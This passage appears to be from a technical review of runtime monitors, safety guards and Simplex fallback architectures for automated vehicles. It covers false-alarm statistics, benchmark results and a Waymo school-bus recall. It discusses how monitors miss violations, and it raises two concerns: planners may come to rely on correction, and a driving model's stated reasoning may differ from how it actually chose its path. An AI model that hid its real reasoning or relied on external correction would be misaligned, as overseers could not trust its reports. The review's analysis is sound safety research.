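Keeping the error within 2.5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 2,950 samples, and keeping it within half a percentage point takes about 74,000. More samples reduce only the random error, so the estimate will still be wrong if the model represents the sensors or the pedestrians incorrectly.

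### Speed and road tests

Ordinary hardware is fast enough to check dozens of rules during a drive. In SENTIL's two-hour road test, a Raspberry Pi had 11.76 milliseconds to complete each round of checks. Checking all 60 formulas took 9.57 milliseconds on average and 11.09 at most, so the monitor missed no deadlines in 87 kilometres. Memory use stayed at 12.3 megabytes.

Each formula takes about 0.16 milliseconds on average. If the time grows in proportion to the number of formulas, the roughly 200 rules that Censi and colleagues estimated for Massachusetts or Singapore would take 32 milliseconds. The monitor could then check all of them about 30 times a second, more than enough for a planner that updates ten times a second.

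The test is weaker evidence of accuracy, because the total of 23 violations doesn't show how many were real or how many others the monitor missed. The comparison with RTAMT is also doubtful. The paper gives RTAMT's time as 47 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi, but cites the same figure for a simulation test on a much more powerful server.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, tested a monitor for Chinese traffic law in a commercial vehicle. It covers six articles of the law and takes about 1.3 milliseconds per round. Each rule has a trigger, which determines whether the rule applies, and a judgement, which determines whether the vehicle broke it. The triggers form a hierarchy. For example, overtaking includes changing lanes, which includes crossing a lane line, so the monitor can skip the more complex checks if the vehicle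 is not on a lane line.

On a closed expressway test site, the researchers staged three violations. The vehicle got closer to the vehicle ahead than the legal minimum of 50 metres, cut in front of another vehicle, and drove along a lane line. The monitor reported all three, the last one 6 seconds after the vehicle touched the line. The researchers allow 6 seconds for an ordinary lane change because 99% of the lane changes in their recordings crossed the line within that time. The test shows that the monitor works in a vehicle, but three violations are too few to estimate how often it would miss a violation or raise a false alarm.

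A fast monitor can still make mistakes at traffic lights. The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (Aniculaesei and Elhajji, 2025) compares the car's distance from the stop line with the distance it needs to stop safely and with the greatest distance from which it can still pass before the light turns red. If the light turns amber when the car is too close to stop safely but too far away to pass in time, the monitor orders emergency braking.

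In simulation, this monitor reacted within 40 to 65 milliseconds at speeds up to 13 m/s, so the car travelled at most 0.85 metres in that time. In 100 runs on straight roads, with target speeds of 30, 50 and 70 km/h, the researchers found no traffic light violations. A manually controlled system replaced the automated one, so the runs are weak evidence of how the monitor would handle a real planner's mistakes.

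Another test consisted of one run at each of 27 distances. The monitor detected every relevant light up to 76 metres away and none beyond that. Below 25 metres, it also treated signals for other lanes as relevant, with one or two such errors at 20 to 25 metres and three or four below 10 metres. A red light for a turning lane could therefore make the monitor brake a car whose own light is green. The monitor also assumes the car detects the change from green to amber.

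The program does not quite match its formulas either. One formula applies when the light is red or amber and the car's distance exactly equals its stopping distance. A moving car may not be at exactly that distance when a reading is taken, so the code sensibly uses an inequality with a tolerance. But the published code tests for red or "red_yellow", presumably the phase just before green, and not for amber alone. Lawyers and engineers could miss this difference even if they checked the formula carefully.

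### Shared perception and unseen triggers

Yu and colleagues' monitor gets its information about surrounding vehicles from the automated driving system it checks. This makes the monitor easier to install, but the system's perception errors carry over to it. If the system misses a school bus's flashing lights, the car may pass the bus without the monitor logging a violation.

A monitor of this kind can catch a planner that ignores information it has, such as one that stops for a school bus but drives off after two seconds while the bus's signals are still in the object list. Suppose a fleet commits 100 school bus violations, 60 because perception missed the signals and 40 because the planner moved off too early. A monitor with the same perception could detect at most 40. In a simulator that supplied perfect information, the same monitor might detect every violation, so detection rates from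 such tests do not carry over to the road.

Brief gaps in perception can also keep a rule from taking effect. At ten readings a second, the 3-second condition in the school bus formula covers 30 readings. If each reading has an independent 95% chance of detecting the signals, all 30 will detect them only 21% of the time, or 74% of the time if the chance is 99%. Engineers can reduce this problem by tracking the signals over time, so that one missed reading does not restart the 3 seconds.

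Giving the monitor its own sensors and software would help more. If the planner's perception misses the signals in 1% of encounters and the monitor's misses them in 5%, both would miss them in 1 encounter in 2,000, provided the errors are independent. Low sun or an unusual bus could affect both, so joint failures would probably be more common. People can also supply wrong information, as a remote assistant in Austin did when a Waymo car needed help with a school bus.

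An unseen trigger is hard to notice afterwards because "if A then B" counts as satisfied whenever A is false, which is known as vacuous satisfaction. Yamaguchi and colleagues' tool can identify it by separating a rule's inputs from its outputs. In one of their examples, a request signal of at least 3 must lead to a grant signal of at least 3 within five time units. If the request never rises above 2, the rule's ordinary margin is 1, which looks like a modest pass. The tool's output margin is infinite because the rule placed no demand on the grant signal.

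For the school bus rule, the signals and the distance would be inputs, and the car's speed would be an output. A monitor could then log "did not apply" separately from "obeyed", so engineers could see how often the rule had applied. But it would log "did not apply" both when there was no bus and when perception missed one. To tell these cases apart, engineers would need other evidence, such as camera recordings that people review later.

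*Drive the Thoughts* checks whether a driving model's stated manoeuvre matches its planned path, but a match doesn't show that the plan is legal. If the model wrongly describes the lights as off and plans to drive past, it passes because the description and the path agree. A model that describes driving on but plans a lawful stop would fail. A match also doesn't show that the stated reasoning led to the path, because a model could choose a path on other grounds and produce a description that fits it.

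### False alarms from noise and thresholds

A single bad measurement can produce a false alarm because one breach of an "always" rule is final. Suppose a car stands still behind a bus for 20 seconds while a monitor reads its speed 85 times a second, for 1,700 readings in all, with independent, normally distributed errors. The chance that at least one reading exceeds the 0.2 m/s limit is about 5% if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, and about 97% if the standard deviation is 0.07 m/s. Engineers can require the excess speed to last for, say, half a second, but the monitor will then report real violations later and miss very short ones.

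Vague legal terms create a different problem. Under Chinese law, a driver who changes lanes must not impede other vehicles, and Yu and colleagues had to decide how much space this requires. They looked for lane changes after which the driver behind braked noticeably or moved away from the usual position in the lane. They also considered how much distance each driver needed to avoid a crash. The resulting minimum gap is 13.6 metres if both vehicles travel at the same speed, and 30.6 metres if the rear vehicle is 5 m/s faster.

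Yu and colleagues argue that a monitor for law enforcement should raise few false alarms, yet the limit they chose for lane changes has a false-positive rate of 24%. Of the 767 lane changes they analysed, the monitor wrongly flagged 160 compliant ones and missed 8 non-compliant ones. These figures imply that most of its alarms were false. Their limit for left turns across oncoming traffic produced 9 false alarms and missed 42 violations. A developer who saw only the monitor's overall accuracy would not know that it flags too many lane changes and too few left turns.

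The researchers then ran the monitor on recordings of human drivers, and it flagged 18.9% of 3,729 lane changes for leaving too little space behind. They had estimated its false-positive rate at 24%, which could produce that many alarms without any real violations. However, that estimate came from a filtered sample that may not represent all lane changes.

Some alarms are correct under the formula but have little practical use. The monitor found speed violations by 95% of the motorway vehicles to which the rule applied, mainly because congestion kept them below the minimum speed, which better driving could not fix.

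### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 encounters with stopped school buses and breaks the rule in 1% of them. Its monitor detects 95% of violations and raises a false alarm in 2% of lawful encounters. It will flag 95 of the 100 violations, but also 198 of the 9,900 lawful encounters. About 32% of its 293 alarms are real.

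| Violations in 10,000 encounters | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 2% | 32% |
| 100 | 100% | 2% | 34% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.2% | 83% |
| 10 | 95% | 2% | 4.5% |

Perfect detection would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, whereas cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to 83%. In the last row, the fleet improves while the monitor stays the same, and violations fall by 90%. Alarms fall only from 293 to about 209, and almost all of those that remain are false.

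The number of alarms is also a poor estimate of the number of violations. In the original example, the alarm rate of 2.93% is almost three times the true violation rate. If engineers know the monitor's error rates, they can correct for this:

violation rate = (alarm rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

This gives (0.0293 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02), or 1%. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false alarm rate. If engineers believed that rate was 2.5% instead of 2%, they would calculate a violation rate of less than 0.5%.

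Patterns in the alarms can help reveal systematic violations. A planner that always moves off too early will cause alarms under the same conditions each time, while random false alarms should be spread across many places and situations. False alarms can also be systematic, for instance if the monitor always misreads one traffic light, so people need to review some alarms from each cluster before attributing the cluster to the planner.

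### A comparison of collision monitors

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) compared four monitors designed to predict a collision within the next 3 seconds. They ran the Apollo driving system, including its own perception, in the CARLA simulator. One set of tests had vehicles cutting in on a highway, and the other took place at an intersection without protected turns.

Two of the monitors, TTC (time to collision) and RSS, use simple physics. SelfOracle, a learned monitor, detects camera images that differ from its training images. The researchers' own FusionMonitor is a neural network that combines data from perception, prediction, planning and control. They set every monitor to raise false alarms in about 5% of safe frames (a frame is one time step of the simulation). In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of unsafe frames that the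 monitor flagged.

| Monitor | Highway precision | Highway recall | Intersection precision | Intersection recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TTC** | 12.9% | 23.1% | 32.5% | 21.6% |
| **RSS** | 15.9% | 31.8% | 37.0% | 26.9% |
| **SelfOracle** | 16.0% | 30.6% | 49.6% | 52.5% |
| **FusionMonitor** | 20.4% | 47.0% | 56.3% | 76.3% |

FusionMonitor did best in both settings, but about four in five of its highway alarms were false. Much of the difference between the settings arises because unsafe frames were less common on the highway (2.7%) than at the intersection (8.7%). If FusionMonitor's highway recall of 47% stayed the same and 8.7% of frames were unsafe, its precision would rise from 20% to about 47%. In these tests, a quarter of the highway scenarios and about half of the intersection scenarios ended in a collision. Collisions are far rarer in real driving, so precision on the road would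 be much lower at the same error rates.

A stricter limit on false alarms makes the monitors miss more unsafe frames. With false alarms limited to about 1% of safe frames, FusionMonitor's highway recall fell to 17.6%, RSS's was 10.8%, and TTC detected no unsafe highway frames. FusionMonitor's lead over RSS is uncertain in this setting because its recall varied between three training runs, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points.

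Cheng and colleagues also counted how many collisions each monitor warned of. At the 5% setting, SelfOracle gave at least one warning before 97.3% of the highway collisions, compared with 81.3% for FusionMonitor. But there were about 59 unsafe frames before each collision, so a monitor that flagged 5% of frames at random would give at least one warning before 95% of collisions. Requiring ten consecutive warnings gives better evidence that the monitors respond to danger. Under that requirement, FusionMonitor detected 34.7% of the highway collisions and SelfOracle 12.0%.

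FusionMonitor needs only 6.26 milliseconds per prediction, but Cheng and colleagues note that its 3-second horizon may not leave enough time to avoid a crash. They took that horizon from research on tightening seat belts before a crash. They trained and tested the monitor on variations of the same two situations, so its performance in others is uncertain. Because it learns to predict collisions, it isn't trained to flag a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

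## What a vehicle can do when a check fails

A failed check affects what happens on the road only if part of the system responds to it. The table lists six possible responses, from mildest to strongest.

| Response | What it needs | How quickly it must act | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Record the violation** | Storage, and people who review the log | No deadline | The car breaks the rule anyway |
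| **Warn** | A person or program that can act on the warning | Early enough for the recipient to react and the car to slow down | Nobody responds |
| **Restrict a command** | Control over throttle, brake and steering | Within one control step, often under 0.1 seconds | The car brakes needlessly or gets stuck |
| **Replace the planned path** | The plan and a prediction of the surroundings | Before the controller follows the plan | The new path breaks another rule, or the car cannot drive it |
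| **Hand over to a simpler controller** | A second controller that can keep the car safe | While that controller can still avoid the danger | The switch comes too late, or the simple controller cannot finish the trip |
| **Stop safely** | A safe place to stop and a way to reach it | Several seconds, including the braking | The car blocks traffic or stops somewhere dangerous |

A car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 21 metres to stop from 13 m/s. If a school bus 35 metres ahead turns on its signals, the car has to start braking within about 1.1 seconds to stop before reaching the bus.

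### Warnings and automatic action

Recording the violation is the easiest response to add, and the monitors in SENTIL's road test and the Chinese expressway test did this in real vehicles. It doesn't prevent that violation, but engineers can use the log to find a recurring fault and correct the planner.

A warning helps only if someone can act on it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out during a turn in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice warned of the altitude and then called "pull up", and the instructor shouted three times over the radio, but the pilot could not respond. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

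A driverless car has to send the warning to its planner or to a remote assistant. An assistant would struggle to assess the scene and respond within 1.1 seconds. To prevent a violation at such short notice, the car needs a guard, a component that changes or replaces a command when a check shows that the command would break a rule. Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars is a simple example.

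### A guard that limits throttle, brake and steering

Guan and colleagues expect practical end-to-end systems to need runtime constraints, because the public evidence for their safety still consists mostly of benchmark results rather than guarantees. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) added a runtime guard to TransFuser v6, a neural network that drives in the CARLA simulator, without retraining it. "Neuro-symbolic" means combining a neural network with explicit rules.

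The guard first reads the scene from data the driving system already produces: detected objects, an overhead map of the surroundings, radar signals and the planned waypoints. Radar can reveal a solid object the network does not recognise, such as debris.

Next, five rules turn the scene into limits on the command. The guard represents throttle and brake as one number, u, which runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). Four rules set an upper limit on u based on obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, and pedestrians who are in the car's way or about to be. The fifth limits steering, and its limit shrinks with the square of the speed to keep the car stable in turns.

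Finally, the guard picks the permitted command nearest to the one the network proposed. Because each rule limits either u or the steering, it does this by cutting each value back to its own limit. A command that already meets all the limits passes through unchanged.

For a red light, the limit depends on the highest speed from which the car could still stop in time:

safe speed = √(2·a·d)

limit on u = (safe speed − current speed) / c, kept between −1 and 1

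Here d is the distance to the stop line minus a buffer, a is the assumed braking rate, and c is a constant that converts a speed difference into a command. If d is 18 metres, a is 4 m/s² and c is 2 m/s, the safe speed is √144, or 12 m/s. For a car travelling at 13 m/s, the limit is (12 − 13) / 2 = −0.5. If the network outputs u = 0.3 with slight steering of 0.1, the guard lowers u to −0.5 and leaves the steering unchanged. The car therefore brakes at half strength instead of accelerating. At 10 m/s the limit would be 1, and the guard would change nothing.

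Patiño Idarraga and colleagues describe these corrections as safe by construction, as long as perception reports the hazard correctly. However, at exactly 12 m/s the formula gives a limit of 0, which lets the car coast, although it would already have to brake at 4 m/s² to stop within 18 metres. The guard therefore relies on its distance buffer and on the car being able to brake harder than the formula assumes.

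None of the five rules covers school buses. Engineers could use the red-light formula with a stopping point just before the bus, which would keep the car from passing. But if the car had stopped 7 metres short of that point, the safe speed would be about 7.5 m/s, so the guard would let it set off again while the bus's signals were still on. Keeping the car stopped requires a further rule that holds u at or below 0 until the signals go off or another release condition applies.

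### What the guard changed

Fail2Drive, the main benchmark in this study, has 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard, but one uses familiar objects and layouts and the other unfamiliar ones. The success rate is the share of routes that the car completes cleanly.

| Test | Driving score without guard | With guard | Success rate without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
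| **Fail2Drive, familiar** | 90.2 | 86.7 | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| **Fail2Drive, unfamiliar** | 79.5 | 80.0 | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| **Bench2Drive** | 94.5 | 89 | 99.0% | 94.8% |

The paper's abstract names both Fail2Drive and Bench2Drive and reports a 15% higher success rate, up to 53% fewer safety-critical collisions and an unchanged driving score. The 15% is a relative increase (10.6 percentage points) and applies only to Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes. On Bench2Drive, the share of failed routes rose from 1.0% to 5.2%. The 53% is also relative and refers to collisions with pedestrians, which fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%. Collisions with other vehicles fell from 4.7% to 3.3%.

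The Fail2Drive scores without the guard come from the public leaderboard, while the researchers ran the guarded version themselves. Some of the 10.6-point gain could therefore be variation between runs, though the gain is probably too large to be only that.

The driving score hardly changed on the unfamiliar routes because the guard replaced collisions with delays, and the score penalizes both. The share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 points. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should treat cautious stops and collisions as different outcomes.

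The driving score and the success rate can both hide a large safety gain. *AutoAgent0* (2026) tests a different guard on Fail2Drive, around a planner called SparseDriveV2. When the guard only checked plans and fell back on cautious driving, collisions dropped by 79%, from 0.445 to 0.095 per route. The driving score rose only slightly, from 66.5 to 69.1, and the success rate fell from 63.4% to 60.0%. Developers therefore need to count collisions, violations and delays separately.

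### Repairing the planned path

*REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) corrects plans as they pass from the planner to the controller in Apollo, an open-source driving system. It checks each plan against Chinese traffic laws written in signal temporal logic, and repairs the plan if its margin of compliance falls below a chosen threshold.

In the worked example, the plan takes the car over a stop line 44 metres ahead after eight seconds, when the tool predicts the light will be red. The tool calculates the rule's margin for longer and longer parts of the plan. The margin is 42 at the start, 28.7 after two seconds, 17.2 after four and 6.15 after six, where it first falls below a threshold of 10.

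The tool then calculates how much a small change in each planned quantity would affect the margin. Distance to the stop line has the most effect, at 0.5 per metre. The tool therefore moves the six-second waypoint back by (10 − 6.15) / 0.5 = 7.7 metres. If a repair would lower the margin, the tool keeps halving the change until the margin improves. A separate check on the final commands can switch on lights or indicators that the law requires.

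In this example, the tool leaves the eight-second waypoint beyond the line, so the car would still cross on red. It would also have to cover 16.6 metres in the last two seconds instead of 8.9. The method therefore depends on Apollo producing new plans and the tool repairing each one as the car approaches.

Sun and colleagues tested the tool in simulation at three junctions where Apollo often broke the traffic light law. The table shows how many of 100 runs obeyed the law.

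| Junction | Apollo alone | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Double-lined** | 40 | 73 | 99 | 80 |
| **Single-direction** | 18 | 26 | 95 | 35 |
| **T-junction** | 45 | 41 | 50 | 43 |

A threshold of 0 often leaves too little time for a repair. A threshold of 1.0 causes needless repairs, because many lawful plans have a margin of exactly 1. At the single-direction junction, the share of plans that the tool changed rose from 3.6% at a threshold of 0.9 to 42.6% at 1.0. The best threshold was chosen using the same scenarios that produced the results, so the tool may do less well in others.

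At the double-lined and single-direction junctions, Apollo's main fault was stopping at a green light, which the law also forbids. The large gains there come from getting the car moving, so they are weak evidence that the tool would stop a car about to run a red light. At the busy T-junction, Apollo sometimes issued a stop command to prevent a crash. This command overrides the planned path, so the repair had no effect.

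Checking and repairing a plan never took more than 12 milliseconds, so speed is not a problem. But the tool assumes accurate sensor data, and the researchers could not enforce seven of the fourteen legal provisions because the simulator lacked features such as working fog lights.

### The Simplex arrangement

If the planner keeps making dangerous plans, another controller can take over. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes an arrangement with a complex controller for good performance, a simple one that guarantees safety, and a decision module that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* compares this arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls.

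Deciding when to switch is the difficult part. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not hit anything yet but which no controller can stop in time. The decision module therefore has to check whether the simple controller could still stop the car after the complex controller's next command. If the module checks every 0.1 seconds, a car that needs 21.1 metres to stop from 13 m/s covers another 1.3 metres between checks, so the module has to switch while the car is still at least 22.4 metres from the obstacle.

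The calculation depends on the accuracy of its model. If the car needs more than 21.1 metres on a wet road, for example, the module will switch too late. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* describes a design that calculates every position the car could reach over a short period and switches if any of them overlaps with an obstacle or another vehicle's predicted position. The design assumes that the other vehicle keeps its speed and direction, so a sudden swerve could invalidate the result.

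The module also needs a rule for switching back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the vehicle is in a safe state, from latched systems, which wait for a stated release condition. A car standing behind a school bus is already safe from a collision, so an unlatched system could return control to a planner that then drives off illegally. A latched system could wait for one of the legal release conditions, but the car would stay there if the system failed to detect that condition.

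Engineers usually have to prove in advance that the simple backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by checking the backup controller's output during operation as well. In one of its case studies, the neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes issue unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevents collisions. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) adds a second backup controller. The first tries to reach a goal safely, and if the conditions for its guarantee fail, the second takes over and tries only to avoid a collision.

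A Simplex system protects only against the dangers its switching condition checks for. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty instructions, such as to enter a restricted area or skip a required checkpoint. A Simplex system that checked only for collisions and similar dangers detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44% of its trips, the same as with no guard. When a monitor also checked whether each instruction would let the car complete the trip lawfully and on its remaining budget, the car completed 73%. In all 30 trips that still failed, the backup controller had taken over but could not complete the trip.

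### Argus and its substitute driver

The backup controller in *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) can keep driving as well as stop. Argus predicts the motion of the car and nearby road users over the next three seconds and checks for collisions, missed stop signs or red lights, and unnecessary stops. In the setting that worked best with the end-to-end system UniAD, Argus takes over when four of the last five checks find a danger of collision or a missed stop signal. It returns control after 20 clear checks in a row.

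While in control, Argus plots a route around fixed obstacles and sets the speed with IDM, the formula for following the vehicle ahead. It treats a red light or stop sign as a stationary vehicle, so the same formula stops the car.

Wang and colleagues tested Argus in simulation with three end-to-end systems. On Bench2Drive, it raised their success rates from 14–17% to 33–40% and roughly halved collisions per kilometre. The paper's headline figure, an average rise of 150% in driving score, is less informative because it combines a 54% rise on Bench2Drive with a 247% rise on a set of long routes. On those routes, scores went from under 1 to about 2 out of 100, and no system completed a route cleanly.

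Argus took over before about 94% of violations, but about 36% of its takeovers were unnecessary. The researchers accept this because they consider a missed danger much worse than a needless takeover. They also tested the design on Apollo, where it raised the Bench2Drive success rate from 12.7% to 36.8%, while REDriver reached 30.5%.

Wang and colleagues prove that the substitute driver cannot hit a vehicle ahead if perception and the model of the car's motion are accurate. This guarantee is narrow, and even with perfect information from the simulator, cars with Argus had about four collisions per kilometre on Bench2Drive. The speed formula also uses a braking rate of 20 m/s², twice the rate the German motorway rules assume for emergency braking.

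Timing could also be a problem on the road. The simulation has 20 frames per second, so four checks take a fraction of a simulated second. But on the researchers' computers, UniAD took 0.53 seconds to produce each plan. At that rate, the fourth check would come 1.6 seconds after the first, and a car at 13 m/s would have travelled 21 metres.

### Cars that brake too much or get stuck

Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, show that an overcautious guard can severely hinder a safe driving program. Their most cautious rule brakes unless the gap would be safe even if the car were at top speed and the vehicle ahead were stationary. On a single-lane road, this rule cut the distance one program covered in 100 seconds from 0.97 km to 0.08 km, although the program had no crashes without a guard. The guard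 slowed the car until the vehicle ahead was out of range, then stopped intervening. The program, which handled empty roads poorly, then slowed to a halt by itself.

Using the actual speeds in the safe distance formula avoided most of this loss, and the car covered 0.89 km. Across all the tests, the car crashed 210 times without a guard and once with one. However, 200 of the 210 crashes involved a program that the researchers had trained to crash.

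A vehicle can also vary how cautious its guard is. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) makes the guard stricter when the planner is less confident. In preliminary experiments on F1TENTH, a platform for small racing cars, this guard matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed setting in familiar conditions and the safety of the strictest one in unfamiliar conditions. The method would help less when the planner is confident but wrong, for example because it has never learned the school bus rule.

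A guard that can only slow the car cannot get it past an obstacle. In *AutoAgent0*, adding a guard that brakes when the following distance is unsafe lowered SparseDriveV2's success rate on Fail2Drive from 63.8% to 55.6%. A guard that adjusts speed along the planned path lowered it to 48.8%. In one run, this second guard avoided a collision but then left the car stopped until time ran out.

*AutoAgent0* adds a recovery step for such cases. When the guard rejects all the planner's paths, a vision-language model (an AI model that takes both images and text) chooses a manoeuvre, such as creeping forward, reversing or passing on one side. A program turns this manoeuvre into a path and checks it, and the model can revise its choice if the path fails. With better object detection in place, the recovery step raised success from 74.0% to 83.4%, but collisions rose from 0.050 to 0.145 per route. The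 model takes seconds to respond, so it can help a car that has already stopped but cannot replace fast braking. These tests also took place in simulation.

Stopping is not always safe either, because a car may stop in a fast lane or on a railway crossing. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a ground vehicle can come to rest in a safe location, unlike an aeroplane, which has to keep flying. A guard that relies on stopping needs to keep such a location within reach, or at least move the car out of dangerous areas before stopping it.

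### Conflicting rules and justified violations

Two rules can require opposite actions. The TransFuser guard avoids this because its four speed rules only set upper limits, so it can always apply the lowest one. The drawback is that no rule can require the car to keep moving, for instance to clear a junction or avoid being hit by a lorry from behind.

Two of Bombarda and colleagues' rules conflicted. One required braking when the gap ahead was too small, and the other required moving into the right lane when it was free. They rewrote the conditions so that only one rule can apply at a time, and the car now brakes only if the right lane is occupied. This guarantees a single command, but it may not be a good one, because their definition of a free lane considers only vehicles ahead. The car could pull in front of a faster vehicle coming from behind.

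A guard that strictly enforced a rule against crossing a solid line could cause a crash by keeping the car from swerving round a child. A rulebook would allow the less serious violation, but REDriver and the TransFuser guard use simpler fixes. In REDriver, an emergency stop takes priority over the traffic-law repair. The TransFuser guard has no rule against crossing lines, and it checks a narrower strip of road when the planned path leads round an obstacle, to avoid blocking the manoeuvre. In one test, however, the path led into the oncoming lane, and the guard could only keep the car stopped until the run timed out.

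### Planners that rely on correction

A planner can come to depend on a guard if developers train it with the guard switched on. Suppose a planner in training tries to pass a school bus that has its stop signals on, and the guard stops the car each time. The planner never receives a penalty for passing the bus, so it doesn't learn to stop. If the guard later fails to detect the signals, the car will drive past.

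The TransFuser guard and *AutoAgent0* avoid this risk during operation because they don't change the planner's network. The risk could return if developers retrain the planner on drives that the guard corrected, and *AutoAgent0* proposes using records of its interventions for further training. Such records could help if the training treats each correction as a planner mistake. Developers can also test the planner in simulation with the guard off, and log its original commands alongside the corrected ones on the road. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guard should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace that confidence.

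## Evidence from vehicles on real roads

Almost all the guards in the previous section ran in simulation. There is much less public evidence about how automated vehicles follow traffic rules on real roads. The main sources are a Chinese field test designed to provoke violations and the official documents on Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company.

### A monitor in the trunk

At a Chinese driving competition, Jian and colleagues monitored 20 systems from research institutions. Each vehicle drove on real roads among virtual traffic. A monitor in the vehicle's trunk received the paths of the vehicle and the virtual road users in real time and compared them with the legal requirements for the scene.

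The researchers built 15 scenarios from road markings and virtual vehicles whose movements the test vehicle triggered. They modelled these on urban situations in which human drivers often break the law. Eighty-five percent of the systems made illegal lane manoeuvres, including crossing double solid yellow lines, changing lanes across a solid white line, and straddling a dashed line for too long. More than half failed to yield to other road users, including emergency vehicles, pedestrians at marked crosswalks, and oncoming traffic going straight on at junctions without signals.

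Each percentage is the share of systems that committed a violation at least once, so a system that crossed one line illegally counts the same as one that did so in every scenario. A system with a 12% chance of a lane violation in each of the 15 scenarios would have about an 85% chance of committing at least one. The result therefore shows that violations were widespread among these systems, but not how often any of them broke the rule. The scenarios were also meant to cause violations, so the percentages are not everyday violation rates.

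Jian and colleagues suggest that many systems represent other road users as physical objects, without representing who has legal priority. This would explain the failures to yield. But the monitor recorded only motion, which would have looked the same if a system had represented legal priority correctly and misjudged the gap.

The test was also easier for the monitor than ordinary traffic would be, because the monitor received the virtual vehicles' paths as data and did not have to detect those vehicles with sensors. Still, one monitor could check 20 different systems without access to their planners, because it needed only their paths and surroundings. A regulator could use the same approach to test vehicles from competing companies.

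### How a software release led to school bus violations

The Waymo case occurred during ordinary service on public roads. Waymo reported its cause to the regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo designed its cars to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Afterwards, the software sometimes classified a car that was stopping or waiting for a school bus as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

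The feature for avoiding priority vehicles predated the release, but Waymo states that this behaviour appeared only with the new prediction method. A test of the prediction software alone might have missed the fault, because the violation depended on how another part of the system used the prediction. A closed-loop test could have caught it if the car had to wait long enough at a simulated bus and the simulation reproduced whatever caused the system to treat the car as being in the way. The recall report does not explain why testing before the release missed the problem.

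Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo found this event through field monitoring and later identified it as the first known case of the fault. The event did not lead to a citation.

In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses with their stop arms out. They found the cause and wrote a fix. On 30 October, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to issue the fix outside the normal release schedule. After validating it, Waymo installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. The company links 12 citations to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, and reports no collisions.

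The fix stops the system from ranking the need to avoid impeding other vehicles above the duty to stay stopped for a school bus. In a rulebook, this would mean correcting the order of two rules. Both rules are sensible on their own, so checking each separately would not have revealed the mistake. A monitor for the bus rule could have detected the resulting violations, at least when the car had recognised the bus and its signals.

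This fault probably does not explain every incident. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported in December that Atlanta's public schools had recorded six passings since May. If Waymo is right about when the behaviour began, any passings before the August release must have had another cause. Waymo's reference to "increased rates" in October also implies that its cars had sometimes passed school buses before.

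### The first investigation and the recall

NHTSA opened its first investigation on 17 October, after media reports of an event in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and down its left side. It passed the bus's crossing control arm, close to the students getting off, and then the extended stop arm.

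This incident also happened on 22 September, but it may not be the event in Waymo's recall report, because that car slowed to 5 mph and this one stopped. NHTSA's opening document lists one incident from the media and none from the manufacturer. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time. NHTSA concluded from that mileage and its discussions with the company that earlier similar incidents were highly likely.

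Austin's school district, Austin ISD, collected its own evidence with cameras mounted on its buses. In a letter to Waymo, it counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

Five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district in writing that software updates were in place. But installation only began that day and took until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars still running the old software. Their dates and software versions would show how many of the five the fix failed to prevent.

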